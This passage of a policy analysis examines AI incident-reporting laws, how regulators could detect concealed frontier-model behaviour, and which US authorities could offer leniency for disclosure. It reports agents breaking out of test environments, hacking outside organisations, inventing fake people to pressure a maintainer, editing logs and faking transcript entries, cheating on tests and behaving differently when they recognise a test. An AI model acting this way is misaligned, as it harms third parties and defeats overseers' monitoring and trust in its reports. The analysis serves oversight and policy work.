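Legislators have tried broader definitions and then narrowed them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's last committee hearing, lists lawmakers' concessions to the bill's opponents, one of which limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. New York's governor first signed a version of the RAISE Act that covered incidents providing "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, according to National Law Review. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the law closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four categories as SB 53. Since the breach,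 OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened, so some of the industry's resistance may have weakened.

Under the narrow definition, which covers only deaths, a lawyer could tell at once whether an incident must be reported, and the agency would not be swamped with reports. But the government would learn almost nothing new, since an AI incident that killed 50 people would be on the news.

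A broad definition requires developers to report events earlier, but one that is too broad can give the agency more reports than it can handle. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found only three in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. A rule covering entry into somebody else's system would have produced three reports, while one covering any run with possible internet access would have produced more than 141,000.

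If the definition of reportable behaviour is vague, companies can argue that they don't have to report. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that faced unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave regulators confusing answers and insisted that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problems that regulators had identified.

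A precise rule can have the same weakness if it contains a convenient exception. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception could become a similar loophole.

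Wei and Heim's wider framework shows that no single definition has to do all the work. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- its policy goal, which may be learning or accountability;
- who submits and receives reports;
- the type of incident, whether safety, security or rights;
- how far the risk has materialised;
- whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary;
- whether reporters are anonymous;
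- what the receiver does afterwards.

They distinguish four stages in how far a risk has materialised. A hazard is a condition in the system, such as a model's ability to hack. It becomes a situation once the system is exposed to an outside environment, for instance through a badly sealed test. The outcome is either a near miss or a harm event. The state laws require reporting only after a harm event, except for deception.

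In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm, and near misses tend to go through voluntary systems that do not punish the reporter. An AI law could likewise require developers to report a short list of events and protect them when they voluntarily report events on a longer list. This division would suit cooperation credit, because prosecutors generally reward only voluntary disclosure, so bargains with developers would naturally concern the longer list. If Congress made every loss of control reportable, it would learn about more incidents but could leave developers with less to volunteer.

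### Reporting before the facts are known

Arnold and Llerena object to the states' deception category mainly because a developer often cannot tell whether it applies without a thorough investigation. The government wants the report to help it find out whether a model deceived anyone or whether an event reveals greater risk, so the law should not require those answers before a report is due.

Requiring every element at once makes this worse. Suppose that, on the day staff find the logs, a lawyer thinks each of three elements is 60 per cent likely to be met: the model was deceptive, the evaluation exclusion does not apply, and catastrophic risk increased. If these are independent, the chance that all three are met is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. New York's "reasonable belief" standard does not solve this, because a lawyer who thinks an event is 22 per cent likely to qualify will probably advise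 that nobody yet reasonably believes it does. Further investigation could raise the figure and create a duty to report, so the company also has a reason not to investigate.

The remedy is to separate the notice from the analysis. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would get in the way of containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details later. Wei and Heim favour the same phased approach for severe incidents and point to the EU's law, which permits an initial report before the investigation is complete. The state laws already allow a developer to amend its report, but they also require it to explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, which amounts to a legal conclusion. A developer's lawyers would hesitate to write one within 72 hours, since plaintiffs could use it against the developer.

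Early notice also has drawbacks, because some notices would be false alarms and each would establish a date on which the company knew of a problem. Arnold and Llerena address the false alarms by matching the reporting burden to the breadth of the rule. If reports are short and easy to prepare, the law can cover many events and keep the narrow categories for disclosures that take more work. The second drawback is harder to address without protection for the notice itself, similar to the marker in antitrust law.

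They would make reporting depend on how much the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Reports could cover unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a report would no longer depend on either. They would also let an agency revise the list as familiar events stop being informative.

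This is a sensible guide for writing rules but a poor test for deciding a particular case, because whether an event was unexpected depends on what the developer expected. A company that wants to avoid reporting can claim that it no longer finds any of its model's behaviour unexpected.

### A definition that an authority can check

A duty to report can work even if it is somewhat vague, because a developer in doubt can file a report and be safe. Cooperation credit needs a more precise definition of what to report, because the authority gives up a penalty in exchange and must be able to verify what it receives.

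California cannot yet verify whether a developer that reports no incidents has had none. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting developers to manage their risks while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It argues that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

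A checkable definition would rely on facts that a computer records, so that an investigator with the logs could apply it without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. It might cover any agent that connects to a system outside its written permissions, uses a credential that nobody issued to it, changes or stops the monitoring of its own work, or copies model weights. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access that its staff saw around 26 May.

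The evaluation exclusion could also be made checkable by requiring developers who rely on it to record, before the run, which behaviour the test is meant to draw out. The exclusion would then cover an agent that lied in a registered honesty test, but not one that broke out of the test environment during a registered hacking test.

Developers could be required to report a dangerous capability when a test result crosses one of their own published thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so it would be clear which results to report. But developers would then have a reason to set the thresholds high. Developers might report agents' blocked attempts as a monthly count, since there could be many, and file a separate report only when an agent targeted the model's weights or the monitoring.

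A rule that covers only models that exceed their permissions would miss some of the worst behaviour. A model that secretly sabotages its developer's safety research may never exceed its permissions, so its logs would show only ordinary work. Covering that case would require a term like "deception", whose meaning lawyers will dispute. The term could perhaps go on the voluntary list, where a mistaken report does the developer little harm.

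The authority also needs to know when the developer learned of the event, which the first alert or staff message about it would show. The developer holds all of this evidence. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years the passages they redact from published documents. A definition meant for credit would need a similar rule for agent logs, and a developer that had deleted them should not receive the discount.

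## Whether regulators could detect concealed behaviour without the developer's help

Investigators can check a definition against the logs only if something prompts them to ask for the logs. Reporting laws did not prompt such requests in 2026. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves. An authority could also hear from an employee or an auditor, or demand a company's records. The probability of detection depends on all these channels, and it determines how large a discount a developer would need to make disclosure worthwhile.

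### Victims and network traces

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the victim owns the records the agent leaves there, such as logins, file requests and the addresses it connected from, and can give them to the police without the developer's consent. But the victim first has to notice the intrusion and work out who was behind it.

Anthropic's three breaches are the least biased evidence on this, because Anthropic found them by searching its own records rather than through a complaint. Two of the victims had noticed nothing, and there is no sign that any of the three traced the intrusion to Anthropic. If each victim independently had the same chance t of tracing an intrusion, all three would fail with probability (1 − t)³, which falls below 5 per cent only when t exceeds about 63 per cent. The three cases therefore make near-certain detection unlikely, but they are too few to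 distinguish a 5 per cent chance from a 50 per cent one.

OpenAI's figures suggest that outsiders have a low chance of detecting concealed behaviour. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and outsiders were the first to publicise two of its incidents, the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki posts. If both are among the 80, outsiders exposed about 2.5 per cent of them. That figure probably understates the chance for events that harm a third party, because many of the 80 may not have affected anyone else's systems, and OpenAI published others before outsiders had much time to find them.

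Even a victim that notices an attack may be unable to identify the developer, as Hugging Face was at first. Wijk and colleagues found that a breach at a customer of the cloud company Modal had let OpenAI's agents run part of their operation from a computing environment the customer rented. Anyone who traced the traffic might have reached an innocent company first. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the safeguards on American frontier models also hindered Hugging Face's own analysis of the attack, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

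Identifying the model behind an attack does not identify who was running it. In July the maintainer of an open-source software project rejected a piece of malicious code and resisted pressure from what looked like several people. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent had invented those people. The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the operator was the Institute, a government body that was testing the model's hacking skills. To the maintainer, this looked no different from an attack by a criminal, a paying customer or Anthropic.

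### Outsiders testing released models

Anyone with an account can test a public model, and users constantly do so unintentionally. This works well for detecting common behaviour. AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests. According to Axios, AISI counted a model as cheating if it tried to complete a task by doing something that the rules forbade or that fell outside the task's limits. Every model it checked attempted to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of test runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. At GPT-5.4's rate, someone who ran such a task ten times would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt. AISI cautions that cheating in this sense does not imply an intent to deceive.

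Outside testers could easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. An outsider who ran 1,000 comparable tests would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one.

Outsiders also have to watch what a model does, because they cannot rely on its own account. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. Members of the public usually have less evidence than AISI, since they see the finished answer but not the full record of the run. They also test a version with its safeguards on, which may behave quite differently from the "helpful-only" version that a developer's researchers use.

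The developer of a closed model, which is available only through the developer's own service, can also suspend a tester's account. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, and governments can then test the model without asking. But open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In work on AISI's list of publications, two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Outsiders can therefore test most of the models with the newest and least understood behaviour only on the developer's terms.

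### Government testing in Britain and the United States

AISI's July incident is the best evidence that a government can discover dangerous behaviour for itself. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately left the agents with internet access, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

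On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They stopped the runs within an hour and then reviewed all 122. In ten of them, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, which shows that Anthropic was the lab behind the actions that OpenAI had said were not its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent that had invented fake identities edited its earlier activity to look harmless once somebody challenged it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It named both developers, and according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second outside tester reported further cases the same day.

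AISI found out what had happened without the developers telling it, but it needed them to supply the models and let it turn off the filters. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", so either company could presumably withdraw. Luck also played a part in the discovery. The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and AISI caught them through general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test. An agent that had sent its data by an ordinary route might have gone unnoticed. AISI has since begun auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

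A prosecutor would also have to take seriously the caveats to its findings. AISI had misconfigured some task prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed by permitted means. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, but a developer could reasonably argue that AISI's mistakes had contributed.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two governments have tested models together before release since 2024, starting with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This testing too depends on the developers' agreement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government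 technology, the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make such access compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency covered models, along with information about their training and safety tests, before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. The duty to hand over information about safety tests could matter more for detection than the government's own testing, because a developer that left out an alarming result would be giving a federal agency an incomplete account. As of mid-November the bill was with two House committees.

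OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, published in June, also includes mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release under that plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government stop or reverse a deployment. Khan adds that the government does not yet have the model access, methods or specialists that such testing requires.

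All of these schemes apply only when a developer releases a model, so the government would never test a model used only inside the company. A developer that noticed dangerous behaviour in May and trained it away by July could also submit a model that passed, and the government would not learn how the behaviour arose.

### Models that recognise a test

An outside test is informative only if the model behaves during it roughly as it does elsewhere. In another published experiment, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can tell it is in a government laboratory might behave better there than in ordinary use.

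Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of the runs it recognises as tests and 10 per cent of all other runs. A tester would see misbehaviour in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9 per cent of runs, less than a fifth of the 10 per cent rate in ordinary use.

Testers can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes it is in a game may do things it would not otherwise do. AISI could not establish when the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was acting on the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

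Developers face the same difficulty but have more ways round it. They can read the chain of thought, compare versions from different stages of training and watch the model at work among their own staff. OpenAI tracks what it calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. But the company conceded in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that auditors will need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. If the developer cannot be sure with all its access, an outside tester who finds nothing can be much less sure.

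### Employees who report

Of the parties considered here, only employees can both know about a closed test and tell an authority without the company's consent. How much regulators could learn this way depends on how many employees know about the test and what they would lose by reporting it.

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI developers from retaliation. The San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill in December 2025 and found that legislators had narrowed this protection between 2 and 5 September, shortly before the bill passed. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The final law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. By the outlet's reading, these employees are protected only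 when they report one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, and to be protected before anybody is hurt, they would have to foresee a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that this would require them to predict the future.

Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways are much broader than SB 53, protecting any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, before or after harm occurs. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even before harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated its criticism when it concluded that the law gives no protection before harm, though the criticism holds for anything smaller than a catastrophe.

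The case for narrowing the bill's protections came partly from its supporters. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that the more people the law protected, the more of them might use it unfairly against their employers, and that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but it has less force when an employee reports confidentially to a government office.

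The two engineers who read the logs in the earlier example might well fall outside SB 53. If they maintain the test servers, assessing catastrophic risk is probably not their job, and an agent that got round a network block would be hard to present as a danger to more than 50 lives. Even if the law covered them, it would protect their salary and benefits but does not mention company shares that an employer takes back. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. New York relies on an older state law that covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whatever the employee's job title.

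The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than California's law. It will lapse unless it becomes law by early January 2027, when this Congress ends. Federal protection for AI staff was apparently still a proposal in June 2026, when OpenAI included it in its framework. Khan notes that the proposed provision depends on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI left undefined.

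Wider protection could raise p considerably. Suppose 20 people at a developer know about an event. Five have protection and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, while the other 15 have none and each has a 0.5 per cent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.995¹⁵, or about 16 per cent. If the law protected all 20 and each had a 2 per cent chance, p would be about 33 per cent, enough for a 75 per cent discount to induce disclosure when there are no civil suits. If only two people knew, however, p would be about 4 per cent even with both protected.

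### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes that audits cover released products, internal deployment and how a company makes safety decisions. An auditor with this access could find an event that no outsider had heard of.

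Today's auditors can do much less. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They say an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Outside assessors get non-public access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can influence when they assess, what they examine and what they publish. Audits can therefore catch an honest company's oversights, but a company that tries to hide something has a good chance of succeeding.

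Mandatory audits would not necessarily let regulators detect concealed behaviour without the developer's help. OpenAI's framework would require large developers to hire an auditor every year. Khan objects that the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. She suggests that companies file confidential, unredacted versions of the reports with a regulator.

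An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside the developer, ideally with standing access. The six days that METR and Redwood staff spent at OpenAI's offices, with the company's cooperation, are the fullest public example so far of what one might see. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board, and the investigators expanded and revised their report considerably. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's systems, so an evaluator at a reluctant company might have received only the first 285 transcripts.

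The records were not wholly reliable. At least 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent, contained commands or results that the agents had faked. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped recent history.

Three people could not read everything either, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The AI assistants that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. These assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One assistant's write-up did not make clear that an agent was plainly being deceptive when it tried to get a malicious change into a private Hugging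 Face repository. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the assistants had deliberately misled them. They think human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' errors, but that an unaided review would have been infeasible in the time they had.

### Compulsory demands for records

Regulators can issue a subpoena or similar order without the developer's consent. California's investigation revealed dozens of losses of control that OpenAI had not published, more than any other outside channel did in 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can similarly require documents about general-purpose models and, if those are not enough, evaluate the models.

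But an authority seldom issues such a demand without a reason to suspect something. California acted after the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki had made OpenAI an obvious target. A developer that had suffered no public embarrassment would probably have received no demand. California also had to rely on OpenAI's own count.

A demand also reaches only what the company has kept. American companies generally have to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect litigation, but that duty is little help with a closed test that nobody outside the company suspects. Even the transcripts that OpenAI handed over within weeks gave only approximate start and end times, with no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. An attorney general's office that received the same files a year later, without the engineers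 who understood them, would find them hard to use.

### How likely detection is for four kinds of event

The ranges below are rough judgements based on the evidence above. The last column applies Kaplow and Shavell's rule that an authority must forgive at least 1 − p of the penalty, which assumes no civil suits.

| Event | Most likely route to an authority | Detection probability | Smallest discount that would induce disclosure |
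|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a third party | The victim, then a demand for records | 10–70% | 30–90% |
| Misbehaviour in a public model | Users and outside testers | 50–90% if frequent, under 10% if rare | 10–50%, or over 90% |
| Misbehaviour in a model used only internally | An employee | 5–20% | 80–95% |
| Worrying result in an internal test | An employee | Under 5% | Over 95% |

The first range is wide because victims vary. A large, damaging breach of a company with a good security team is likely to come out, but a brief intrusion into a small organisation probably is not. Misbehaviour in an internal model gets a higher grade than a test result because more people work with the model and might notice something odd. The Justice Department's largest partial discount, 75 per cent, would be too small to induce disclosure in either of the bottom two rows.

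### Is detection weakest where early disclosure is worth most?

Disclosure is most useful before the model is released, because an authority can still warn other developers or ask for more testing. The table suggests that this is also when concealment is safest for the developer.

Whether the behaviour stays inside the developer's network matters more for detection than whether the model is public. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. But the breach came to light because the agents had reached someone else's servers.

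Concealment may also be temporary, because outsiders can find the problem later if the developer releases the model without fixing it. On 28 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A developer that hid a similar result before launch would have to expect outsiders to report it.

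A tester who finds the behaviour has not shown that the developer knew about it. Suppose a test result has a 3 per cent chance of leaking before launch, outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of finding the same behaviour afterwards, and in a fifth of those cases an employee or a subpoena reveals that the company knew. The chance that the concealment comes out is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 13 per cent. That is four times the original figure, but the penalty would still have to be discounted by 87 per cent to make disclosure worthwhile. Outsiders would also find the behaviour only after launch, when the developer's report would have lost much of its value.

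The argument therefore holds for contained behaviour, and most strongly for models that a developer repairs before launch or never releases. Some of these cases are among the most useful for other developers to learn from, because a company that has repaired a fault knows how it arose and what removed it.

### Measures that would raise detection

GovAI recommends specifying what data frontier developers must preserve. The gaps in OpenAI's transcripts suggest that such a rule should require a time for each action, the version of the model, and a copy stored where the agents cannot alter it. The rule would still depend on the developer to create and keep these records, but it would depend less on the developer's candour, because an inspector can establish that a log is missing without knowing what was in it. The effect would be modest unless inspections were frequent. If the logs for one of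 a developer's 200 sets of tests had disappeared, an inspector who checked 20 sets in a year would have a 10 per cent chance of picking that one.

GovAI also wants more reliable attribution of agents to whoever runs them. One way is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's requests that identifies the responsible developer or customer to the receiving site. An identifier would have helped the owner of the German wiki, where the agents posted openly. It would have done little for the maintainer whom AISI's agent deceived, since an agent that invents people or works from somebody else's computer can omit the label. Identifiers also depend on developers attaching them. A legislature could instead require developers to search their logs when a victim sends them traces of an intrusion, and penalise false answers. Hugging Face would then not have had to wait until OpenAI happened to find its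 credentials.

Audit access is harder to compel. A statute could set the terms, for instance by letting auditors retrieve data directly and report to an authority without the company's permission. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. But Wijk and colleagues relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand how the company had assembled its datasets, and a law can more easily make a company open its files than make its staff volunteer information that isn't in them.

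Protecting every employee and contractor who reports dangerous behaviour to a public authority would require the least help from developers. A company could respond by letting fewer people see the logs, which would leave fewer people able to spot a problem or report it.

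## Which United States authorities could grant leniency

An authority can trade leniency for a report only if it has a penalty to forgive and the developer's lawyers can rely on its promise to forgive it. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the state attorneys general can each make such a promise about their own cases. But they mostly penalise a developer for what it says or fails to file, and seldom for what its model did.

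### The Justice Department

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation, or who knowingly sends it code in order to damage it. Recklessness under the statute applies only to the damage an intruder does after breaking in on purpose. A company commits such a crime only through people, and courts hold it responsible for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee in that sense, so prosecutors would have to find a human at the developer who intended the intrusion.

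Proving intent would be difficult even in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's staff had the agents attack practice targets in a closed test, and nothing published suggests that anyone told them to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor could point to the warnings OpenAI had before the attack, but those suggest carelessness, perhaps recklessness, and do not show that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter another company's servers.

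The case becomes easier if staff learn that an agent is inside somebody else's system and let it continue, because a human has then chosen to continue the intrusion. Prosecutors can also prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that began deleting its agent logs after a first escape might meet that test, but one that merely neglected to read them probably would not.

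Fraud statutes apply to the developer's own statements. Wire fraud, the broadest, requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Executives could be guilty of it if they sold a model on safety claims that they knew a test had disproved. But the company in the earlier example, which finds the behaviour a month before launch, has not yet sold anything. Prosecutors would have an offence to treat leniently only if the company hid the result and launched.

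The Justice Department is better placed to keep a promise of leniency. Its corporate enforcement policy is guidance that a company cannot enforce in court, but prosecutors who ignored it would discourage other companies from confessing, and a signed non-prosecution agreement works much like a contract. However, the policy covers only criminal cases.

### The FTC and the SEC

The FTC's case against a developer would rest on deception, so its interest depends on what the company has told the public. If a company has publicly claimed that its tests run in sealed environments, a report that an agent escaped from one may show that the claim was false. A company that never described its testing has much less to fear from the FTC, and so less to gain from its leniency.

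The FTC also has few penalties to reduce, because it normally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it. The FTC could offer a developer a shorter or milder order, which would have some value because a standard order might require outside assessments for years. But it has no general programme of credit for self-disclosure, so the developer's lawyers could not estimate beforehand how much leniency to expect.

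The SEC regulates companies that sell securities. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as CNA explains, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely financial impact. The SEC defines an incident in terms of harm to the company's own information systems. An agent's attack on another business would count as the developer's incident only if the agent also compromised the developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over the company's Artifactory service.

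Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, so they already have to follow the filing rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Other developers will have to follow them if they go public, although the SEC can already pursue a private company that deceives the people who buy its shares. A company that went public without disclosing a fault serious enough to delay its main product would be an obvious target. The SEC has given credit for self-reporting since it issued the Seaboard Report in 2001, and has sometimes sought no penalty at all, so it could credibly offer leniency to developers that misled investors. But a model behaviour that endangers the public can be immaterial to investors. For example, a model that quietly undermines its developer's safety research may have no effect on this year's revenue.

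### State attorneys general and the size of their fines

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain penalties written for frontier developers. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer can violate the law by failing to report an incident, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaching its own published safety framework. The RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

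The table shows how long a developer would take to earn enough to pay these fines. The last row assumes that concealing one incident broke all three laws and that each state collected $3 million, the higher of New York's two caps.

| Fine | Developer with $500m a year | $5bn a year | $50bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m (California, or New York's first violation) | 17.5 hours | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes |
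| $3m (New York, later violations) | 2.2 days | 5.3 hours | 32 minutes |
| $9m (three states at $3m each) | 6.6 days | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |

The largest developers are closer to the last column than to the first. For them even the full fine is trivial, and credit is worth less than the fine because a company that stays silent might never be fined. If a reportable test result has a 5 per cent chance of coming out, the expected fine for concealing it is $50,000 under California's law. Lawyers might charge more than that to prepare the report.

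SB 53 at least creates a fault that a company could confess. A developer that ran a hacking test without the safeguards promised in its framework has broken the law, whatever its agents intended. Suppose it must also report an incident that happened in the test. If it reports, it could be fined up to $1 million for breaking the framework. If it conceals both the breach and the incident, it risks fines of up to $2 million, but with a 5 per cent chance of exposure its expected fine is at most $100,000. California would have to forgive at least 90 per cent of the fine for reporting to cost no more than concealment, and the statute has no schedule of reductions. Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, but the exemption does not stop the attorney general from using them.

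Attorneys general can make larger threats under general law, as California did when it sued OpenAI. An attorney general can settle such claims, and a court can make the settlement binding. But California's unfair competition law also allows district attorneys and some city attorneys to sue, so even within the state a developer would have to satisfy other officials too.

### Why one authority's promise does not bind another

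American law treats the federal government and each state as separate sovereigns. The Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that both may prosecute the same conduct, so even an acquittal in one system does not bar a case in the other. If the Justice Department declines to prosecute, the FTC and the SEC can still bring their own civil cases, and neither agency can waive a state's penalty.

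Suppose that a concealed event could lead to a $10 million penalty from each of three authorities, and that the chance of detection is 20 per cent. Concealing the event has an expected cost of $6 million. If the developer reports it to one authority, that authority waives its whole penalty, but the other two learn of the report and each has a 60 per cent chance of collecting its own. Reporting then has an expected cost of $12 million. The developer would report only if each of the other two had less than a 30 per cent chance of collecting.

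No authority can make promises on behalf of Congress. The Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats and outside groups want the new majority's oversight to cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. If a developer makes a confidential report this winter, Congress could question its chief executive about it in public next spring. Private plaintiffs are also free to sue, because a prosecutor has no power to waive their claims.

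Authorities coordinate penalties to some extent. Since 2018, a Justice Department policy has directed prosecutors to consider what a company is paying other authorities for the same misconduct, to avoid duplicate penalties. Authorities can also negotiate a joint settlement and announce it on the same day. These measures help a company already facing penalties, but a company still deciding whether to report cannot use them to predict the total, and the 2018 policy can reduce only the federal share.

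The federal government and the states are in open conflict over AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. In July the FTC voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override some of those laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority. A federal prosecutor seeking to make a joint promise to a developer would be asking for help from state officials whose laws the Justice Department is trying to overturn.

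Federal opposition to state AI laws may not protect a developer, because California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws that apply to every business.

### The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary

The FRONTIER Act would create the first federal office whose job includes receiving reports of dangerous model behaviour. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to House committees on 23 July. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. Developers would send incident reports to the Under Secretary, and members of the public, including victims, researchers and employees, could do so confidentially. Every three months, large developers would also have to summarise their assessments of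 catastrophic risk from internal use. The Under Secretary would license private "independent verification organisations" to assess the biggest developers at least twice a year.

The Under Secretary could not grant leniency, because the power to seek penalties for breaking the Act's transparency and reporting rules belongs to the US Attorney General and to any state attorney general who opts in to the scheme. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. State attorneys general who opt in are also entitled to receive the incident reports, so a developer's confidential report would go straight to officials who could sue over it.

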